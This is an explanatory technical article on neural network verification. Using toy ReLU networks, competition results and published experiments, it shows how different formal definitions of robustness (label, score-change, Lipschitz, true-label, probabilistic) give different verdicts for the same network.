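# How the choice of robustness definition changes what neural network verification finds

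## What a neural network verifier proves

Neural network verification is the field that tries to prove mathematically how a trained neural network behaves. Ordinary testing checks the network's outputs on a finite list of inputs. A verifier is a program that takes the network and a precise statement about it, usually of the form "for every input in this set, the output has this property". It then tries to prove or refute that statement for the whole set, including inputs that nobody has tested.

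The property people most often want is robustness, which means that a small change to an input should change the output little or not at all. This is too vague to prove, so a verifier needs a formula. Researchers have defined robustness with several formulas, and the same network can satisfy one and violate another.

### Scores and labels

An image classifier is a function from numbers to numbers. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the input is 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image. The output is ten scores, one per digit, and the label is the digit with the highest score. An image whose highest score is 4.1 for "7" gets the label "7" whether its score for "1" is 4.0 or −3.

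A neural network passes its input through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by constants set during training, adds them up, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(z, 0). A ReLU is active when it leaves a positive number unchanged and inactive when it turns a negative number into zero. If every ReLU stays in one state, the whole network is a linear function, because it only multiplies by constants and adds, so all of its more complicated behaviour comes from ReLUs switching between states.

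Here is a network small enough to check by hand. Its input is an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and its labels are "flat" and "edge":

score for flat = 0.3
score for edge = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

One of the two ReLUs is always zero and the other equals the difference in brightness, so the label is "edge" when the pixels differ by more than 0.3. The uniform grey image (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.3 for "flat" and 0 for "edge".

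### Adversarial examples and the perturbation ball

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that accurate image classifiers misclassify some images that look ordinary. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of networks, gives an example in which a network confidently labels an image "0" but labels it "5" after a faint pattern of changes, though a person would still read a 0. Such an input is called an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that adversarial examples rarely arise by chance but that an attacker can compute them easily. It also describes a series of defences that withstood the known attacks and then failed against better ones. Researchers are interested in proof because a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak.

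A proof needs a numerical definition of "small change". This is usually a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input. Which inputs the ball contains depends on the distance measure. The maximum distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean distance, written ℓ2, is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

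For the same image and ε, the toy network's label can be stable in the ℓ2 ball but not in the ℓ∞ ball. Around the image (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.2, the ℓ∞ ball is a square in which each pixel ranges independently from 0.3 to 0.7, and the ℓ2 ball is the disc that fits inside this square. The square includes the corner (0.7, 0.3), where the pixels differ by 0.4 and the label is "edge". In the disc, the pixels differ by at most 0.2 × √2, about 0.28, so the label stays "flat" throughout.

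The gap widens with the number of pixels. On a 784-pixel image, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball lie at a Euclidean distance of 28ε from the centre, so an ε is hard to interpret without its distance measure. Part of the appeal of ℓ∞ is that its ball is a box, with a separate interval for each pixel, and many verifiers work with linear constraints of this kind.

### Queries and verdicts

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the general form of a verification query. It consists of a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs, and it asks whether, for a network f,

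for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

For the toy network, P could be "both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6" and Q could be "flat scores higher than edge". A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but not Q.

A verification query can cover input regions other than a ball around a single input. For example, the ACAS Xu benchmark contains networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. For one of its queries, the verifier checks whether the advice can ever be "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

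In practice, the query is a text file in a standard format called VNN-LIB, and the network is a second file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple example of a query, with little more than a lower and an upper bound for each input and a single inequality between two outputs. The inequality is the reverse of the property being checked, because the file describes a counterexample. For the toy network, the file would give the bounds on the pixels and the condition "edge scores at least as high as flat". If no input fits that description, the network has the property.

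A verifier returns one of three verdicts for each query. "Verified" means that no counterexample exists, and "falsified" means that the tool found one and returns it. "Unknown" means that the tool reached no conclusion, often because time ran out, so the network may or may not be robust.

A sound verifier never returns "verified" for a false statement. A complete verifier proves or disproves every statement it is given if it has enough time. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), PyRAT's developers claim that their verifier is both sound and complete on ReLU networks, given enough time. In the next year's competition, each ACAS Xu query had a limit of 116 seconds, and even a complete verifier returns "unknown" when it hits the limit. Incomplete verifiers are designed to be faster, but they fail to prove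 some true statements.

The two definite verdicts also differ in how far one has to trust the program. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A "verified" verdict usually comes with nothing of the kind, and verifiers have bugs. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, constructed networks whose robustness follows from the way they built them. With these they uncovered an implementation bug and several problems of numerical tolerance in popular tools. (Many verifiers treat the network as computing with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds.)

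### Bounding the outputs and splitting cases

In the toy network's ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5), both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The crudest method pushes these intervals through the network one operation at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 0.2, and so does ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The edge score is their sum, so it is at most 0.4. Because this bound is above 0.3, the method can't prove robustness and returns "unknown".

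Yet the statement is true. The two ReLUs can never both reach 0.2, because they depend on the same difference with opposite signs, and the interval calculation ignores this connection. One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU is zero, and if x₂ is larger, the first is zero. In both cases the edge score is at most 0.2, which is below 0.3, so the verdict is now "verified".

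Another remedy is to bound each ReLU by a straight line instead of a constant. If z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.1 and ReLU(−z) is at most −0.5z + 0.1. Adding the two lines cancels z and gives an upper bound of 0.2 on the sum of the ReLUs, without any splitting.

On networks of realistic depth, the straight-line bounds become loose too, and the strongest tools combine both remedies. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, computes these bounds on a graphics processor. If they don't settle the query, it splits the problem, for instance on whether a particular ReLU is active, and bounds each part again. It drops the parts it has settled and keeps splitting the rest. This procedure is called branch and bound. Several other tools first run a quick search for a counterexample, since finding one answers the query.

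Verification is difficult because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. An ACAS Xu network, which is tiny by current standards, has 300 ReLUs and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good bounds show that many ReLUs cannot switch anywhere in the ball, and those need no splitting. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) notes that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs that can switch.

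In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues gave a proof that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions can be checked quickly, and no known method solves all of them in polynomial time. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) traces the difficulty to the ReLUs rather than the input values. If the right state for each ReLU were known, the remaining problem would be linear, and standard methods could solve it quickly.

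### How large a network

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Particular queries on very large networks can be easy, and parameter count is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the constants that training sets). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN verified all 18 queries about it. Some of those queries let a single pixel vary, and others let all 150,528 input values vary. On two vision transformers, a more intricate design, the same tool verified only 123 of 200 queries within the time limit, though neither network has more than 76,000 parameters. This comparison somewhat overstates how much easier VGG-16 is to verify, because the makers of the transformer benchmark had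 removed the queries that a simpler method could prove.

A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer queries as verified. This could be an advance or an error, and there is no way to tell which from the benchmark. The benchmark also excluded every query for which an attack had found a counterexample, so a program that always printed "verified" would probably have lost no points. Elsewhere in the competition, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

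On the main track's 3,373 queries, the winner, α,β-CROWN, verified 1,982 and falsified 1,182, leaving about 200 unresolved. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting, falsified 1,007 queries, not far behind the winner, but verified only 544. Most counterexamples seem easy to find, and the heavier computation mainly helps to prove that none exist.

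Verifiers still mostly cannot handle language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to verify which word-piece GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, will choose next, and succeeds on 40% of samples at a radius of 0.002. The bounds include an experimentally derived safety factor of 2, so these results are not strictly proofs.

### Who chose the formula

When a sound verifier returns "verified", it has proved only that the formula a person chose for the query file holds for all the inputs the file describes.

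In the Vehicle tutorial the choices are easy to see, because the reader types them in line by line. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, and an altered image that breaks this rule does not count. The distance is ℓ∞, and ε is 0.005. The digit recorded in the dataset must score strictly higher than each of the other nine. Any of these choices could reasonably have been different, and the exercises at the end invite the reader to try another distance or a stricter condition on the scores. The choices are hard to see once the specification is translated for a verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a one-line definition of robustness for small images turns into a VNN-LIB file of a couple of thousand lines.

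Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen observe that the "vast majority of works" try to prove that the label stays the same within an ℓ∞ ball. The competition is more mixed. Based on the benchmark sizes that Ladner and colleagues list, roughly two thirds of the main-track queries test whether the label stays the same over some set of inputs, but only about a third do so for an ℓ∞ ball around a given input. Nearly another third, 1,080 queries, come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers, whose boxes enclose reworded versions of a sentence. Much of the remainder concerns other properties, such as prediction error or the stability of a controller.

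Even under the most popular definition of robustness, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, as Brau and colleagues put it, and a stable prediction may still be wrong. If the network reads a 3 as an 8, the proof guarantees that it will keep reading an 8 throughout the ball.

Specialists also use the word "robustness" for different properties. The equation Cordeiro and colleagues give for robustness limits how far the whole list of scores may move, without mentioning the label. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen require the label to stay the same, however much the scores change. A verifier can check either property.

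## The main definitions, and a small network on which they disagree

Most definitions of robustness require the network's answers near a given input to agree with some reference answer. A formal definition must specify which inputs to examine, the region around each one, the reference answer, which aspect of the network's answer must stay the same, and whether it must stay the same throughout the region or only in most of it.

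### The five choices

Local robustness concerns one given input x̂, such as an image from a test set. Global robustness concerns every input in some domain, including inputs that nobody has collected. "Pointwise robustness" can mean local robustness, but it can also mean a number. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines the pointwise robustness of a network at x̂, also called the safe radius, as the smallest ε at which the ball of radius ε around x̂ contains an input that the network labels differently from x̂.

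The region around x̂ is usually a perturbation ball, but in region-based robustness it is a set chosen by meaning or from data. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) builds such regions from labelled inputs. A clustering algorithm groups the inputs by closeness and keeps splitting any group with mixed labels until every group has a single label. Each group then becomes a ball around its centre, whose radius is the average distance of its members from the centre. The verifier checks whether the network gives the group's label everywhere in that ball. The method assumes that every input in the ball really has that label, which no verifier can check. The tool also could not encode Euclidean distance, so for clusters built with that distance the researchers verified only a smaller region inside each one.

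*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) lists three candidates for the reference answer: the network's own answer at x̂, the correct label of x̂, and the correct label of the perturbed input. A verifier can use the network's own answer without any labels, and the correct label of x̂ is normally in the dataset. The correct label of the perturbed input is hard to get because it requires an oracle for inputs that may never have existed before. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes this version as typically not measurable for that reason.

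Some definitions require the network's label to stay the same, which one might call label-preserving robustness. ("Label-preserving" can also describe a perturbation that doesn't change the correct label, which is a claim about the region and not about the network.) A weaker definition requires only that the label never become one particular wrong label. Gopinath and colleagues call this targeted robustness, and give the example of a car that must never read a green traffic light as red, though reading it as yellow may be tolerable. Other definitions ignore the label and limit how much the scores may change.

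The remaining choice is whether the label must stay the same for every perturbation in the region or only for most of them. A verifier normally checks the first, so even one rare counterexample is enough to fail the network. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) surveys the alternative, which is to estimate the probability that a random perturbation leaves the label unchanged. This requires choosing a distribution of perturbations. Zhao argues that the probability is more useful when nobody is attacking the system, since engineers usually need to keep a risk below some threshold rather than at zero. It is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker, because an attacker does not choose perturbations at random.

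### The formulas

For an input x, f(x) is the network's list of scores, f_k(x) is the score of class k, and label(x) is the class with the highest score. The dataset records y as the label of x̂, and c(x) is the correct label of any input x. The distance between two inputs or two lists of scores is d. For lists of scores, d is the largest difference in any single score.

The local definitions all begin "for all x, if d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, then", and differ in how the sentence ends.

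| Definition | What must hold for every x in the ball |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness, CR(ε) | label(x) = label(x̂) |
| Strong classification robustness, SCR(ε, η) | f_y(x) > η |
| Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ) | d(f(x), f(x̂)) ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L) | d(f(x), f(x̂)) ≤ L · d(x, x̂) |
| True-label robustness | label(x) = c(x) |

The names in the first four rows come from *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* by Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021). Their formula for CR uses the dataset's label y instead of label(x̂). The two versions agree whenever the network is right at x̂. If the network is wrong there, it fails their version but can still pass the one in the table. They nevertheless argue for comparing with the network's own output when training for robustness, because using y would penalise a network that is stable but mistaken, and so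 mix up accuracy with robustness. SCR does not allow this separation, because someone has to specify which class's score to check.

SCR exists largely for use in training. Training methods adjust a network by following the slope of an error measure, and a condition on a single score has a useful slope, while the operation "take the highest score" does not. The example below uses a threshold of 0.52, which Casadio and colleagues report from earlier work on training with logical constraints.

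Global robustness has two free inputs instead of one:

for all x and x′ in the domain: if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then label(x) = label(x′) (global CR)

for all x and x′ in the domain: if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ (global SR)

Global LR replaces δ with L · d(x, x′). A query of this kind relates two runs of the network, so verifiers commonly encode two copies of it, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. Katz and colleagues limit the change in every score, whereas Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, limit the change in one chosen output. Katz and colleagues also use δ for the input distance and ε for the output, the reverse of the usual letters, so "(δ, ε)-robust" and "(ε, δ)-robust" can mean the same thing.

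A global version of true-label robustness would simply mean that the network is right on every input in the domain. The ball drops out.

The probabilistic definition replaces "for all x in the ball" with a probability. Zhao's local measure is the probability that label(x) = label(x̂) when x is drawn from a stated distribution over the ball. Averaging this probability over the distribution of inputs gives a global measure.

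Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, put some twenty published methods into one template. It describes the counterexample. Given x̂, find an input x* such that

- x* belongs to the set of allowed inputs,
- x* satisfies a constraint on its distance from x̂, with a parameter α, and
- the network's behaviour at x* counts as a failure, with a parameter β.

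The network is robust at x̂ if no such x* exists. For CR on images, the allowed inputs have pixel values between 0 and 1, the distance is at most α, and the failure is a change of label. For SR, the failure is a change of more than β in the scores. There are two ways to turn the template into an optimisation problem. One is to find the smallest α at which a failure exists, which for label changes is the safe radius. The other is to fix the ball and find the largest β, which gives the smallest δ for which SR holds.

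The distance can also be between descriptions of a scene rather than lists of pixels. One method that Dreossi and colleagues cover searches over such descriptions, which a renderer turns into pictures, and defines a failure as a violation of the specification of the whole system that contains the network. The template can be this general because the failure condition can be almost anything, but that also means we can't tell from the template which definitions will agree on a given network.

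### Four inputs, four patterns of verdicts

Here is a network small enough to settle the matter by hand. It has one input x, between 0 and 2, and two classes, A and B. With R for ReLU, the score for A is

p(x) = 0.45 + 0.1x + 4R(x − 1) − 4.1R(x − 1.1) + 4R(x − 1.5) − 4R(x − 1.505)

and the score for B is 1 − p(x). Below x = 1 all four ReLUs are inactive and p has a slope of 0.1. Each time x passes one of the numbers in the brackets, another ReLU becomes active and the slope changes.

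| Range of x | Slope of p | Value of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.1 | rises from 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 1 to 1.1 | 4.1 | rises from 0.55 to 0.96 |
| 1.1 to 1.5 | 0 | stays at 0.96 |
| 1.5 to 1.505 | 4 | rises from 0.96 to 0.98 |
| 1.505 to 2 | 0 | stays at 0.98 |

The score for A reaches 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the label is B below that point and A above it. The two scores change by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the distance between two outputs is the change in p.

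We use four inputs, 0.55, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5, and assume that the correct class of each is A. We set ε = 0.1, η = 0.52, δ = 0.05 and L = 1.

Around 0.55 the ball runs from 0.45 to 0.65, and p rises across it from 0.495 to 0.515. At the lower end p is below 0.5, so the label is B and CR fails. SCR already fails at the centre, where p is 0.505. But p never differs from its value at the centre by more than 0.01, which is well within δ, so SR holds. LR also holds, because the output changes by only 0.1 times the change in the input.

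In the interval around 0.7, p rises from 0.51 at 0.6 to 0.53 at 0.8. The label is A throughout, so CR holds. SCR fails because 0.51 is below the threshold of 0.52. SR and LR hold because the slope is the same as before.

In the interval from 0.9 to 1.1, centred on 1.0, the lowest value of p is 0.54, so CR and SCR both hold. However, p rises from 0.55 at the centre to 0.96 at the right-hand edge. This change of 0.41 is more than eight times δ, so SR fails. Dividing the change by the distance of 0.1 gives 4.1, so LR fails as well.

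Around 1.5, p is 0.96 in the left half of the ball and at most 0.98 in the right half. CR and SCR hold. SR also holds, because p changes by at most 0.02. But all of that change happens within a distance of 0.005, so at x = 1.505 the ratio is 0.02 / 0.005 = 4, and LR fails.

| Input | CR | SCR | SR | LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| 0.7 | holds | fails | holds | holds |
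| 1.0 | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| 1.5 | holds | holds | holds | fails |

No input satisfies all four definitions, but at least two inputs satisfy each definition. The network, the inputs and ε are the same in every column, and no verifier was involved, so the disagreement comes only from the formulas and their parameters.

A small shift of the centre can change a result in the LR column, because local LR compares each input in the ball only with the centre. If the centre moves from 1.5 to 1.45, the steep step is still inside the ball, but x = 1.505 is 0.055 from the centre. The ratio there is now 0.02 / 0.055, about 0.36, so LR holds. A network can therefore satisfy local LR and still have steep slopes near x̂. Global LR rules out slopes above L because it compares every pair of inputs.

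If the label must stay the same, the choice between "all" and "most" matters only for the input 0.55. Three quarters of the ball around 0.55 lies above 0.5, so a perturbed input drawn uniformly from it keeps the label with probability 75%. For the other three inputs, the probability is 100%.

### Adding the correct labels

So far only the four chosen inputs have a correct class. Suppose the correct label is B for every input below 0.5 and A for every input above it. The network then labels every input correctly, setting aside the tie at 0.5. It has true-label robustness near 0.55 but fails CR there, because its label correctly changes at 0.5. A network that passed CR at 0.55 would have to mislabel the inputs between 0.45 and 0.5.

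Suppose instead that the true boundary is at 0.65. At 0.7 the network passes CR as before, with the label A from 0.6 to 0.8. But the inputs between 0.6 and 0.65 are really B, and the network is wrong on all of them. Here a sound verifier would return "verified" for a ball that contains errors. (With this boundary the correct class of 0.55 would be B, so the first row of the table no longer applies.)

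These two cases show that neither CR nor true-label robustness implies the other. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, make the same point for inputs made of bits, with an extreme example in which the correct label depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so even the correct function fails at every input if the label is required to stay constant. For this reason they prefer the true-label version, which they call exact-in-the-ball, though they admit that evaluating it requires knowing the correct function outside the training data.

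The gap can also be large in the other direction. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" when certain bits are all 1, and measure distance by the number of bits that differ. Suppose the correct rule looks at two bits and the learned rule looks at a hundred. On a random input the learned rule almost certainly answers "no", and by their formula it takes 50 flips on average to change that answer, so the learned rule is very robust when measured by changes of label. It is hardly robust at all when measured by errors, because an attacker can create a mistake by setting the correct rule's two bits to 1, which takes one flip on average. The correct answer is then "yes", while the learned rule still answers "no".

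Diochnos and colleagues also state when the definitions agree. If the network is right at x̂ and the correct label is the same throughout the ball, then label(x̂), c(x̂) and c(x) are the same class, so the three comparisons are equivalent. Both conditions are reasonable for a clear photograph and a tiny ε. But the second is an assumption about the world, and it is least likely to hold for inputs near a boundary between classes.

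Near such a boundary, CR requirements can contradict each other. If a dataset labels the input 0.45 as B and the input 0.55 as A, then with ε = 0.1 both balls contain 0.5, and no network can give that input both labels. Casadio and colleagues consider this a drawback of CR and SCR, and recommend avoiding both.

Global CR requires any two inputs at most 0.1 apart to have the same label. Because x = 0 and x = 2 are connected by a chain of steps of 0.1, they would also need the same label. Any network that uses both labels on a connected domain therefore fails global CR, unless it can leave some inputs undecided. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) gives an artificial function that satisfies global CR because its two classes tie across a whole strip, where either label is acceptable.

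A more practical remedy is to let the network abstain. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, gives a version of global robustness in which two nearby inputs must have the same label unless the network abstains on at least one of them. The small network would satisfy it at ε = 0.1 if it abstained whenever neither score exceeded 0.505. It would then abstain on inputs from 0.45 to 0.55, and any two inputs with different labels would be more than 0.1 apart. The drawback is that it would give no label on 5% of the domain, including the input 0.55, which it classified correctly with the boundary at 0.5.

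### Which definitions imply which

If LR(ε, L) holds at x̂, then SR(ε, εL) also holds there. For any x in the ball, the output changes by at most L · d(x, x̂), which is at most εL because d(x, x̂) ≤ ε. The converse fails for a given L. At the input 1.5, SR holds with an output change of only 0.02, but LR does not hold.

With ε = 0.1 and L = 1, LR implies SR with δ = 0.1, but the table uses δ = 0.05. A network with a slope of 0.8 across the whole ball would pass LR and fail SR at the table's settings, because its output could change by 0.08. No row of the table shows this combination, but one that did would not contradict the proof.

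Casadio and colleagues add that some models satisfy SR but fail LR for every L. This can happen with functions in general, but not with a fixed ReLU network, which has finitely many linear pieces and therefore a steepest slope. LR holds once L is at least that steepest slope. On the small network, L = 4.1 is enough everywhere.

SCR implies CR if η is above 0.5 and the scores are non-negative and sum to one. Class y then scores above 0.5 at every input in the ball, so the other classes together score below 0.5 and the label is always y. The converse fails at the input 0.7.

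Both conditions are necessary. With three classes and η = 0.4, the true class could score 0.42 while another class scores 0.45. If the scores need not sum to one, a true-class score of 0.6 exceeds the threshold, but another class may score 3. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which converts raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one, but a verifier often works on the raw scores, and checking SCR on those proves nothing about the label.

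At these parameters, neither CR nor SCR implies SR or LR, and neither SR nor LR implies CR or SCR. SR and LR hold at the input 0.55, where CR and SCR fail, and the results are reversed at 1.0.

Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a blurred digit that a network labels "7" with a probability of 51%. If a small perturbation raises the probability to 91%, CR holds, although the network has become much more confident for no good reason. If the perturbation lowers it to 49%, CR fails, although almost nothing has changed. They consider the CR result wrong in both cases, which seems right if a person or another program reads the probability. But if the rest of the system uses only the label, the rise to 91% is harmless and the drop to 49% may trigger a different action, so CR is the more suitable definition.

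The margin at x̂, which is the gap between the highest score and the next one, connects the two pairs. If no score moves by more than δ, the highest can fall by at most δ and any other can rise by at most δ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2δ. A network that satisfies SR(ε, δ) with a margin above 2δ therefore satisfies CR(ε). If a network has a Lipschitz bound L, then by the same argument its label cannot change at any distance below margin / (2L). *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives this form for the ℓ∞ distance.

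At input 0.7 the scores are 0.52 and 0.48, a margin of 0.04. Between 0.5 and 0.7 each score has a slope of magnitude 0.1, so the margin changes at a rate of 0.2 and the guaranteed distance is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. This is the exact distance to the label boundary at 0.5. With the looser bound L = 1, the guaranteed distance is only 0.02. The LR verdict in the table is therefore too weak to prove CR at 0.7, even though CR holds there.

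### Translating one query into another

Wurm proves that, for the ℓ∞ distance, any SR query can be converted into a CR query with the same answer, and vice versa, in time proportional to the size of the original query. At first sight, this conflicts with the fact that CR and SR can disagree about the same network at the same input.

Wurm turns an SR query into a CR query by building a new network from two copies of the original. One copy has the centre x̂ built into its constants, so it always outputs f(x̂). The other receives the varying input x. A final layer subtracts the two outputs in both directions and adds one more output that always equals δ. This constant output is the highest exactly when no score has moved by more than δ, so checking SR on the original network becomes checking whether the new network's label ever changes from the constant class.

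For the small network at x = 1, the enlarged network has five outputs. Two are p(x) − 0.55 and 0.55 − p(x), two more are the corresponding differences for B, and the last is always 0.05. At x = 1 the differences are all zero, so the constant output is the largest. At x = 1.1 the first difference is 0.41, so the label changes and CR fails on the enlarged network. This matches the SR result on the original network, as it should, although CR still holds on the original network.

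In the other direction, Wurm adds layers that compute by how much any other class outscores the given class, and sum these amounts. For class A on the small network, the result is R(1 − 2p(x)). It is zero throughout the ball exactly when A is never behind. CR then becomes SR with δ = 0, because an output that starts at zero and never moves stays at zero. Around 0.7 the new output is zero everywhere and SR holds. Around 0.55 it is zero at the centre but 0.01 at x = 0.45, so SR fails. Both verdicts match CR on the original. (An output could also be constant at some positive number, which would mean that another class was always ahead. Wurm adds a further small network to exclude this.)

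Because of such translations, none of the definitions makes verification easy. Wurm shows that for ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ distance, deciding CR, SR, LR or global SR is co-NP-complete. This is the counterpart of the NP-completeness result for finding counterexamples, with short proofs for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. Such a proof lists which ReLUs are active and which output condition fails, so that only a linear problem is left. The argument relies on a ball with flat sides, and Wurm notes that it fails for Euclidean distance, where the constraints are no longer linear.

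Two definitions can be equally hard to verify in the worst case and still give different verdicts. With the translation, a verifier built only for label queries can settle an SR question, provided the user runs it on the enlarged network and interprets the verdict as one about SR.

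## Image classifiers checked for label, score change and Lipschitz bound

Hand-picked inputs can show that definitions of robustness disagree, but not how often they do so on trained networks. To measure this, Casadio and colleagues trained eight image classifiers and ran a verifier on each to check CR, SR and LR around 200 test images.

### Training for a definition

Four of the networks classify 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images from Fashion-MNIST into ten classes of clothing, such as coat, sandal and bag. The other four classify German traffic signs, reduced to ten classes and to greyscale images of 48 by 48 pixels. The verified networks have only 30 hidden neurons. Their outputs are raw scores, limited to between −100 and 100, because the verifier, Marabou, cannot handle a softmax.

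For each dataset, the baseline network learned only from the ordinary loss, an error measure that falls as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. Each of the other three networks also had a penalty for violating one property: SCR, SR or LR. No network had a penalty for violating CR, because a label provides no useful gradient for training.

The penalties come from DL2, a method that Marc Fischer and colleagues published in 2019 for turning a logical property into a quantity that training can reduce. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works for SR. DL2 replaces the statement "a is at most b" with the number max(0, a − b), which is zero when the statement is true and otherwise grows with the violation. Adding penalties expresses "and", because the sum is zero only if every penalty is zero. Multiplying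 them expresses "or".

The definitions also cover every input x in the ball, and training cannot evaluate infinitely many inputs. It instead uses one bad input found by an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, moves the image back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. Training then computes the penalty at the final image and adds a fifth of that penalty to the ordinary loss.

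Casadio and colleagues used the ℓ∞ distance with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. Suppose PGD ends on an image at distance 0.1 from the original, and the scores have moved by 8. The SR penalty is zero because 8 is less than δ, but the LR penalty is 8 − 10 × 0.1 = 7.

### What Marabou verified

The table gives the percentage of test images for which Marabou verified each definition.

| Dataset | Trained for | CR | SR | LR |
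|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | baseline | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fashion | SCR | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fashion | SR | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0 |
| Fashion | LR | 34.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | baseline | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | SCR | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | SR | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | LR | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0 |

After ordinary training, Marabou verified CR on only three of 200 images for the small baseline network. A larger baseline with 100 hidden neurons still labelled 88.2% of the Fashion test images correctly. However, the ball is fairly large, as its ε of 0.1 is twenty times the value in the Vehicle tutorial.

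The results differ most between definitions on the networks trained for LR. On Fashion, Marabou verified SR for all 200 images and CR for 68, so 132 images, or 66%, passed SR without passing CR. On traffic signs, at least 185 images did. The reverse also happened in a few cases. For the Fashion baseline, Marabou verified CR for three images and SR for one, so at least two passed CR without passing SR.

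An image can fail CR even if no perturbation changes the network's prediction, because Casadio and colleagues' CR uses the dataset's label, so every misclassified image fails. The 100-neuron network trained for LR misclassified 13.4% of the Fashion test set. If the small network was about as accurate, and the queries followed the published formula, roughly 27 of the 132 images would have failed for this reason.

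Others may have been robust even though Marabou did not prove it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) states that some kinds of training make networks easier to verify as well as more robust, so the rise in CR from 1.5% to 34% could reflect both effects.

The 65.8% in the table doesn't match a sample of 200 images, for which every percentage should be a multiple of 0.5, as all the others are. The nearest possible values are 65.5% and 66.0%. One image may have been dropped, since 131 out of 199 is 65.8%, but the figure could equally be a misprint.

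### Unmatched parameters

LR(ε, L) implies SR(ε, εL), so LR with ε = 0.1 and L = 10 guarantees that no score moves by more than 1. Casadio and colleagues checked SR with δ = 10. An image whose scores move by 5 at the edge of the ball therefore passes their SR check and fails their LR check, even if the scores change at a steady rate. Part of the gap between 100% and 0% thus comes from the parameters rather than the definitions. A matched comparison would check SR with δ = 1, or LR with L = 100.

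The mismatch affects training too. The SR penalty disappears once the scores move by less than 10, while the LR penalty remains until they move by less than 1 at the edge of the ball. Casadio and colleagues conclude from the table that training for a stronger property helps to verify a weaker one. That may be right, but the results would look much the same if a tight limit trained a network better than a loose one. Training a network for SR with δ = 1 would help distinguish these explanations.

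The case for SR rested on the blurred digit whose probability of being a 7 moves from 51% to 91% or to 49%. Casadio and colleagues contrast it with a clear digit at 85%, where SR and CR agree. A fall to 83% satisfies both, and a fall to 45% that changes the label violates both.

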